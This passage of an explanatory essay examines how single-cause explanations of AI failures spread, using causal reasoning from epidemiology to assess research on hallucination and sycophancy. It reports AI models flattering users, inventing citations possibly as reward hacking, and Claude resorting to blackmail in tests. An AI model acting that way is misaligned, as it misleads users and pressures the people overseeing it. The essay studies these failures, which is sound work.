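# How single-cause explanations of AI failures spread and shape safety priorities

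## What a single-cause explanation is and how to test one

Several striking failures of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a standard one-sentence explanation. Models state falsehoods with confidence because the tests that rank them reward guessing. Models flatter their users because the people who rate their answers reward flattery. Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail in a test because its training text contained so many stories about evil AI. Each explanation names one factor and suggests a remedy, which is to change the tests, the ratings or the stories.

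A single-cause explanation treats one factor as the reason a failure happens, whether its authors meant that or readers interpreted it that way. Unqualified examples are easy to find in print. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical introduction to language models, contains the sentence "Sycophancy emerges because human raters typically prefer responses that are polite". Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) likewise gives one cause for blackmail. Whether such a claim is true depends on what "cause" means and which part of a chatbot's development the claim refers to.

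### The stages that make a chatbot

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), a study of where in training sycophancy arises, describes a standard sequence of three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The resulting base model mostly just continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the base model on example conversations that show the wanted answers, and it begins to behave like an assistant. Finally, in preference training, they train it on judgements about which of two answers is better.

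The two best-known methods of preference training use those judgements differently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would choose, then adjusts the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the pairs, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

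Real training recipes are more complicated. The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained in three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, and a stage that taught it to handle long documents. The model then went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and, finally, reinforcement learning, which largely used tasks with answers that a program can check. For the larger of the two model sizes, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

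The Olmo team deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, so a failure that is present before supervised fine-tuning may not have come from ordinary web text. Developers also do not always use every training stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training. Preference training alone cannot explain a failure in a model that never had it, unless the failure came in with data from another model that did.

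### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A necessary cause is one the failure cannot happen without, and a sufficient cause is one that guarantees it. Most things that people call causes are neither. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the standard example, in which experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire, though they know it was neither necessary nor sufficient. An overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight, and there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot.

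On Mackie's account, the experts mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were together enough for a fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Other sets could also have produced a fire. Mackie therefore calls the short circuit an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an INUS condition. If A is the short circuit, X the rest of its set, and Y all the other sufficient sets, the fire happens exactly when (A and X) or any set in Y holds, and neither A nor X is enough alone. Mackie adds that "A caused the fire" usually also implies that A and X were both present and that no set in Y was. People who repeat a causal sentence about an AI model seldom check that no rival set was present.

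Language models fail some of the time rather than always or never, so a looser notion of cause is more useful here. A contributing cause is a factor that raises the rate of a failure in at least some conditions but isn't the only factor that does. For example, smoking is a contributing cause of lung cancer, though many smokers never develop it.

The fallacy of the single cause is to infer from "A caused this" that "A was the only cause of this". The epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland (2005) suggest where this habit comes from in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. A lamp needs power, wiring, a working bulb and a closed switch, yet people learn to think of the switch as the cause because it acts last and is usually the only part they have to touch. Preference training is somewhat similar for many chatbots, because it comes late and developers can change it without repeating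 the expensive earlier stages. This makes it easy to blame for a failure, whether or not it was a cause.

### Levels of explanation

The question "Why does this model flatter?" can be about the stage of training at which the flattery arises, the data the model learned it from, the mechanism inside the model that produces it, or the incentive that favours it, whether that is a rating, a test score or a company's revenue. These are different levels of explanation, and an answer at one level does not rule out an answer at another.

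Yang and colleagues studied sycophancy at more than one level. To find the the stage of training involved, they tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. To study mechanism and data, they isolated a direction in the model's internal activity associated with agreeing with the user and confirmed that adding or subtracting it could change how sycophantic the answers were. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated that direction, but called this evidence suggestive, not proof of cause. They ran no experiment on incentives, but observed that developers tend to gain from the extra engagement that flattery brings, while users bear the risks.

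Confusion starts when a claim at one level implies an untested claim at another. "Preference training causes sycophancy" names a training stage, but most listeners also take it to mean that the judges preferred flattering replies, which is a claim about the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with the open Olmo and Tülu model families that separate the two claims. Preference training with DPO passed on sycophancy through data that looked neutral, and the sycophancy came from the models that had written the answers. These results fit the claim about the stage but not the usual assumption about the data.

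Even within one level, the answer depends on what the investigator compares, which Mackie calls the causal field. "What causes influenza?" can mean why some people catch it and others do not, or why, among people who have all been exposed to the virus, only some fall ill. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl that requires both particular genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, calls it dietary. In the same way, a laboratory that puts one base model through several kinds of post-training will tend to find that post-training makes the difference, while a laboratory that applies one post-training recipe to several base models will tend to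 find that pretraining does.

### Two factors, each of them the main cause

Some arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose a model's rate of bad answers depends on two factors, A and B, as follows.

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 5% | 10% |
| A present | 10% | 50% |

Removing A from the model that has both factors cuts the rate from 50% to 10%, a drop of 40 percentage points. Removing B has the same effect. The two drops add up to 80 points, although the rate with both factors is only 45 points higher than with neither.

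The surplus comes from counting some failures twice. If neither factor ever prevents a failure, and there are no failures that A and B would each have caused on their own, the 50 bad answers in every hundred consist of 5 that would have happened anyway, 5 that need only A, 5 that need only B, and 35 that need both. Removing either factor eliminates the 5 that need only that factor and the same 35 that need both.

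A team that studies A can correctly report that removing it eliminates 40 of the 45 excess points, or 89%, and a team that studies B can correctly report the same figure for B. Each can present its factor as the main cause, and a reader who sees only one of the two papers will conclude that other factors account for only about a tenth of the problem. A third team that adds A to a clean model will correctly find that the rate rises from 5% to 10%, and may call A a minor influence.

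Epidemiologists have long known that the shares of a disease attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In a hypothetical table of head and neck cancer, Rothman and Greenland give yearly rates per 100,000 people of 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. In the last group, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol, and with more factors the sum of such shares has no upper limit. They also describe a dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares for other causes, such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and objected that far less than 40% was left over. That objection works only if every case has exactly one cause, though the estimate may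 well have been too high. Krieger (2017), in *Health equity and the fallacy of treating causes of population health*, found the same error in prominent work some 80 years after the first clear refutations.

Failure rates can also establish that two factors matter without showing how they work together. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) illustrates this with a cohort of two people. The first falls ill after either of two exposures, and the second only after both. On average, each exposure alone produces 50% illness and the two together produce 100%, which looks like plain addition of separate effects. The figures would be the same if one person responded only to the first exposure and the other only to the second. Evidence about internal mechanisms therefore has to come from something other than failure rates.

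### Four tests

Four tests help to judge whether a proposed cause deserves its place, and each has a characteristic way of misleading.

1. Follow the failure across training stages. If it is already there before the suspected stage, that stage did not create it, though it may have made it worse. The test needs checkpoints, which few developers release, and it is sensitive to the choice of starting point. On a measure of how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, Yang and colleagues found a rate of 66% for the base version of SmolLM3, a small open model, 25% after midtraining and 53% after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the rate or doubled it, depending on which earlier version one takes as the baseline. The stage where a failure appears may also not be where it originated, since much fine-tuning data consists of text from other companies' chatbots,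 which had already been through preference training.

2. Change the suspected cause alone. This is an intervention test: vary one factor, hold the rest fixed, and measure whether the failure changes. In one of the experiments that Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report from Anthropic, a base model read an added set of invented stories about well-behaved AIs before its chat training, while a comparison model skipped the stories. Misbehaviour in the company's tests fell significantly. Stories can therefore shift the behaviour. The experiment added new stories and left the old ones in place, however, so it is weaker evidence that the old ones produced the behaviour to begin with.

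3. Remove the suspected cause and see what remains. A large remainder means that other causes are at work, or that the removal missed its target. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an attempt to filter Olmo 3's preference data with a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of sycophancy. Taking out 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. That could clear the data of blame, but if neutral-looking pairs can carry sycophancy, the filter may simply have removed the wrong ones. Redundancy is another trap. Had the table above read 50% for A alone, B alone and both together, removing either one would have changed nothing, and a careless reader would have acquitted both. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, warn that this can make a true cause of disease look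 like no cause at all.

4. Ask whether the failure is one thing or several. The idea of a single necessary cause, as *Causal models in epidemiology* points out, presupposes a disease with a clear definition. Smallpox has one, and one virus. "Sycophancy" may not be like that. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, Yang and colleagues found that giving way to pushback on factual questions fell from 78% in the base model to 61% after supervised fine-tuning, while a measure of social flattery, such as validating users and accepting their framing, rose from 53% to 84%. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lines and found a different split. How much a model yields to pressure is usually established before post-training; which questions it yields on takes shape mostly during post-training. Someone who traces sycophancy to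 pretraining and someone who traces it to post-training could both be right, about different quantities.

### The choice of cases

The six cases that follow are hallucination (plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact), sycophancy, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse), blackmail in tests, model collapse (the decay of models trained on other models' output) and adversarial images (pictures altered slightly so that a classifier errs). Each was chosen because its explanation has an identifiable source and was widely repeated, and because later research cast some doubt on it. Selecting on the outcome in this way excludes explanations that survived every test and those that nobody has tested, so the six cases cannot show how common the pattern is among explanations of AI failures in general.

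## Hallucination explained by scoring that rewards guessing

In September 2025, three researchers at OpenAI and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology released *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an explanation of why chatbots confidently state falsehoods. The paper opens with a test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. According to the abstract, models hallucinate because training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the argument with an added experiment, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

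That sentence rests on two arguments, only one of which is about scoring. The first is a theorem about pretraining that shows why a model that has only learned to predict text will make false statements. The second is an analysis of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, and it offers a reason why post-training has not eliminated these errors.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

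Kalai and colleagues generously assume that the training text contains no errors. A model that always says "I don't know", or one that only recites documents from its training data, would then never state a falsehood. But the theorem concerns models that predict text well, which is the aim of pretraining, and neither of these does.

Its central idea is that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are statements from true text and half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement as valid if its probability of producing that statement exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

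error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's own output is false. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model sorts wrongly, and 50% is no better than tossing a coin. |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of erroneous ones, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

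The factor of two comes from the design of the test. When the model wrongly accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The model can also wrongly reject valid statements because it gives them too little probability. If δ is small, it must still give the statements it rejects about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

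A model asked for birthdays that never appeared in its training data might spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, right or wrong, and misclassifies half the test. The two valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, and δ is zero. The bound is about 99.5%, close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365, or 99.7%.

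Predicting the error rate for a whole class of facts requires knowing how many of them the model never saw. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method of Alan Turing's. A birdwatcher could use the same method. If a fifth of all sightings so far are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

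The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, but still has an error rate near 20% because it errs on facts it has never seen. The bound therefore doesn't imply that models get wrong the facts they saw only once. Because such a model can exist, no proof could raise the bound much further.

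"At least 20%" is a simplification. The full theorem, which holds with 99% probability, also subtracts δ, 2/|E| and a sample-size term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the sample-size term is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to about 8%. With a billion, it is half a point. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others.

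Invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination, do not fit the pattern. Kalai and colleagues point out that books and articles should be fairly safe from hallucination because web pages, CVs and other papers mention them repeatedly. They suggest that models often invent references anyway because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

A badly calibrated model can avoid hallucinating, so the theorem does not prove that hallucination is inevitable. For example, a database of answers joined to a calculator would never hallucinate if it returned "I don't know" for everything else. Pretraining pushes the calibration error δ toward zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training does not have this effect. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining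 and much less so after reinforcement learning. Post-training could therefore, in principle, teach a model to abstain whenever it does not know the answer.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore earns a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

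Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and its guesses on the other 40 are right 10% of the time. If it guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong. If it abstains, it gets 60 right and none wrong. The better strategy depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Points off per error | Score if the model guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | −44 | 60 |
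| 9 | −260 | 60 |

In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With guesses as poor as these, any penalty above a ninth of a point makes abstaining the better strategy.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

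Real models differ in much the same way as the two strategies in the table. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, compares two of OpenAI's small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, with 24% of questions right, but it got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest.

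For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison and then told both models to make their best guess every time. GPT-5-mini had abstained on 63% of questions. Once told to guess, it answered nearly all of them. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. About one in ten of the additional answers was right.

This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that o4-mini learned to guess because of them. For that, Kalai and colleagues rely on the further claim that developers choose data, model designs and training methods with benchmark scores in mind, so a method that makes a model more cautious looks worse.

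### Four models with a stated penalty

The experiment in *Nature* illustrates that further step. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in four leading models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

This consistency check cut errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question, which they call an "open rubric". The scores below are average points per question. A "hidden" penalty is one that the graders applied without telling the model.

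| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Hidden 1-point penalty | Stated 1-point penalty | Stated penalty with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the rule was stated, the check helped every model at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers used a different version of the check, which picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

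The comparison between hidden and stated penalties is the closest the experiment comes to an intervention test, because the model and questions stay the same and only whether the penalty for errors is stated changes. All four scores rose when it was stated, so the models do adjust how much they guess in response to the penalty.

The models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct, although the announced rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The models were still overconfident when the test stopped rewarding guessing. Their overconfidence might come from years of training toward accuracy scores or from a poor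 ability to judge which answers are right. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it never changed how any model was trained.

### How several causes became one

Researchers had offered many explanations of hallucination before 2025. The most obvious was that the model lacks a fact and produces something plausible in its place. Kalai and colleagues list others from earlier work, including randomness in how a model picks its words, early mistakes that lead to more mistakes, and misleading associations in the training data. They also cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning a model on facts new to it first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

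"Why Language Models Hallucinate" itself names several causes, including arbitrary facts and models that represent a problem badly. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because it reads text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. The paper also lists questions that are too hard for any computer to solve, questions unlike anything in the training data, and falsehoods that models copy from that data. It cites benchmarks only as a reason why hallucination persists once these causes have produced it.

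OpenAI's summary applies the distinction inconsistently. Under one heading, OpenAI writes that hallucinations persist "partly" because of the wrong incentives and that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But the opening paragraph repeats the abstract's unqualified claim that models hallucinate because standard procedures reward guessing. In the abstract of the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues likewise recast hallucination "as an incentive problem", although their closing discussion also names pretraining as a source.

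Some readers came away with a single cause for hallucination, which was an easy reading of OpenAI's account. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, December 2025), a critique, attributes to OpenAI the view that hallucinations "result primarily from misaligned evaluation incentives". It leaves out the pretraining theorem, which gives hallucination an origin other than incentives.

### Errors despite knowing the answer

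Both halves of the argument mostly concern models that lack a fact and should say so. But models also make mistakes about facts they demonstrably know. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, three small open models.

They asked each model every question six times. They counted an answer as known if the model got it right all six times, and as unknown if it never did. Few questions fell in between. About two-thirds of the answers counted as known on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about a third on Natural Questions. The researchers then asked the known questions again with harmless changes to the prompt, such as an instruction to be truthful or wording that made the user sound nervous. This time the models got between 3% and 14% of them wrong. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national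 animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate replies.

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether both groups of errors respond to steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it toward correct answers. Steering supplies no new information, so it should help only when the model already has the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors when the model knew the answer and 5% to 7% when it didn't. This difference supports the distinction between ignorance and failed recall, though steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected. A model that lacks a fact can either look it up or abstain.

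Some of the errors on known questions were also confident, and these persisted across prompts more consistently than other hallucinations. Several general methods for reducing hallucination worked well on average but failed disproportionately on these confident errors. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment has the same weakness, since a model that repeats a wrong answer will pass it.

Ignorance was still by far the larger problem in these tests. Assuming Llama still got the unknown questions wrong with realistic prompts, errors on known questions made up about one in ten of its errors on TriviaQA and one in twenty on Natural Questions. The study also counted every answer that differed from the official one as a hallucination, so its results don't show whether a model would have abstained if given the chance.

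The proportion is very different with newer models and trickier questions. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both candidates, then adds one fact that rules one of them out. In a simplified version, the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description says the person did not formulate special relativity. A model that follows the strong association between relativity and Einstein will wrongly choose Einstein.

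The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each with less and with more reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model answered correctly when asked about each of the two underlying facts separately. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but slightly raised Gemini's.

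The high shares partly reflect how much factual knowledge these models have. Gemini answered both factual questions correctly about 97% of the time, so most of its few errors were bound to fall among those cases. The error rates within each group are more informative. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the wrong scientist in 6% of cases where it answered both factual questions correctly and in 37% of the other cases. Missing knowledge made errors about six times as likely, but some still occurred when the model had answered both questions correctly.

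Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to frequent associations in the pretraining text that override the decisive detail. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they could not inspect the training data and a simple version of the idea failed. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the cause must be a specific association, for example between a person and a prize, and not fame in general. They also note that the test does not cover invented details or failures to abstain. The models had to pick one of two names, so the results neither support nor undermine the claim about scoring.

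### A preregistered test with invented citations

Zain Naboulsi, who leads AI competency work at the company Sparq, tried to test the incentive account more directly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines whether models invent references because training has rewarded answers that look well sourced. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model.

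The study used 900 questions from law, medicine and other academic fields. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for works that do not exist. Twelve checkpoints, taken from four training stages of three open models, answered every question under four different prompts. An automated system then looked up the citations in the resulting 43,200 answers.

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage of post-training. But the low starting rate is mainly due to base models seldom citing anything. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5% of its answers, against 76% for the finished model.

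The fabrication rate also depended on the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised it from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. Longer answers alone do not explain this difference, because when a prompt asked post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, their fabrication rate was 28 points lower than when they were asked for citations. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the difference shrank to 41.5 points, and one added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, responded to the citation request much as the post-trained models had.

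Naboulsi registered a prediction that if training rewards fabrication, fabrication should rise most steeply for obscure works, where a real reference exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Instead, fabrication rose across all three groups of questions, with no significant extra rise for the obscure ones. In the larger set of fifteen checkpoints, the estimated extra rise was slightly negative.

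That result counts against Naboulsi's version of the incentive account more than against the original. Kalai and colleagues never predicted different results for obscure questions, as Naboulsi acknowledges. The study also did not change the reward that any model received in training. The result also fits a simpler explanation, which is that post-trained models do what users ask, and a model that tries to supply references it cannot check will invent some.

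The timing is harder to explain by rewards. Most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and nobody scores the answers it produces. Preference training added a little, and the final stage added nothing detectable. Scoring could still have contributed indirectly if developers chose the example answers because they improved benchmark results, but the study has no evidence on that.

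Naboulsi also built a crude judge that compared answers using only surface features of their citations, not whether the cited works existed. It chose the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, so its choices depended mostly on citation count. A reward of this kind would favour models that fabricate, but nobody has shown that the developers of these models used one.

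The large differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. In a check against human labels, the automated system caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. One person, Naboulsi, supplied all the human labels. Partway through the study, the system also became more likely to label a given citation as fabricated, though a test found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others.

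### The claim that architecture makes hallucination unavoidable

Ackermann and Emanuilov reject the incentive account altogether. In what they call a "structural rebuttal", they trace hallucination to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of words. It has no contact with the world, no internal state that corresponds to not knowing, and no way to withhold an answer, so it must make one up where its training data is sparse. They argue that no change of incentives can prevent this.

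The paper's evidence comes from an external fact-checker called a Licensing Oracle, which compares a model's answer with a structured database and blocks whatever it cannot confirm. On two sets of questions, about American rivers and about philosophers, no false answer got through. This shows that such a filter is sufficient within the area its database covers, but the argument needs it to be necessary. The paper also reports that some false answers persisted when prompting or fine-tuning made the model aware that it could abstain. Those measures were therefore not a complete cure, but this doesn't show that they had no effect.

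The claim that a transformer cannot withhold an answer is wrong in the sense that matters to users, because a transformer can output "I don't know." GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection and reply that such phrases are only learned patterns, which a model cannot use at the right moments because it has no access to its own ignorance. The *Nature* figures suggest otherwise, since GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it was free to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 22% when it had to answer nearly every question.

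Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Naboulsi trained a simple detector on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, while it was writing citations. On new questions, the detector distinguished invented citations from real ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model's internal states carry some information about which of its references are false. A detector trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations, so the signal may be specific to the task.

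Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that better incentives cannot supply a missing fact and that an external source can. OpenAI itself expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. But they are wrong to treat a background condition as the whole cause. Every language model generates text from learned patterns, yet some state falsehoods almost three times as often as others on the same test, so this shared property cannot explain the difference.

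### What survives

The pretraining theorem still explains how false statements arise in well-calibrated base models when facts are arbitrary and the training data is incomplete. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in training. The theorem does not establish what share of a finished chatbot's errors arises this way.

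It is also true that accuracy-only benchmarks rank a model that guesses above an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. This has plausibly slowed the adoption of more cautious models, which would make scoring one reason hallucination persists. But how much it contributes is unknown, because none of these studies trained the same base model under two scoring rules and compared the results.

Even if scoring has a large effect on hallucination, changing it would help with only some errors. Penalties for wrong answers, which some leaderboards have begun to apply, can discourage a model from answering when it can partly detect its own uncertainty. They help much less when a model makes the same error confidently every time, or when it has learned to comply with requests and invents two references for a user who asked for two.

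## Sycophancy explained by training on human preferences

The usual explanation of sycophancy starts from the fact that people like others to agree with them. If raters prefer answers that confirm their views, a model trained on their preferences will learn to agree. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, described this possibility in a 2021 essay, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Early measurements gave this explanation mixed support.

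### Base models that already agreed with the user

In 2022, Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In their test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language-technology research the model supports. Larger models sided with the user more often. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that large base models did this too, and that RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. If preference training were the source of sycophancy, base models should have shown little of it.

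In 2023, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist repeated the language-technology part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only the company's later instruction-tuned models, which had been trained to follow requests, clearly agreed with the user. That year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM. It grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. By then, base models from two of the three companies tested appeared sycophantic.

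### What raters and reward models prefer

Unlike this earlier work, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, examined the ratings themselves. The researchers first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers had trained all five with human feedback, so this comparison could not isolate its effect.

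The researchers then analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced the human rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

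Another experiment used 266 misconceptions. For each, the researchers compared a convincing reply that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing replies, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no reasons. The agreeing reply usually lost to the explained correction, although it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

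When Sharma and colleagues used this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased: changing an answer to fit the user's belief and repeating the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the researchers wrote that "pretraining and supervised finetuning also likely contribute to sycophancy". Their abstract calls sycophancy "likely driven in part by human preference judgments", and their conclusion mentions "several factors".

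### How "in part" disappeared

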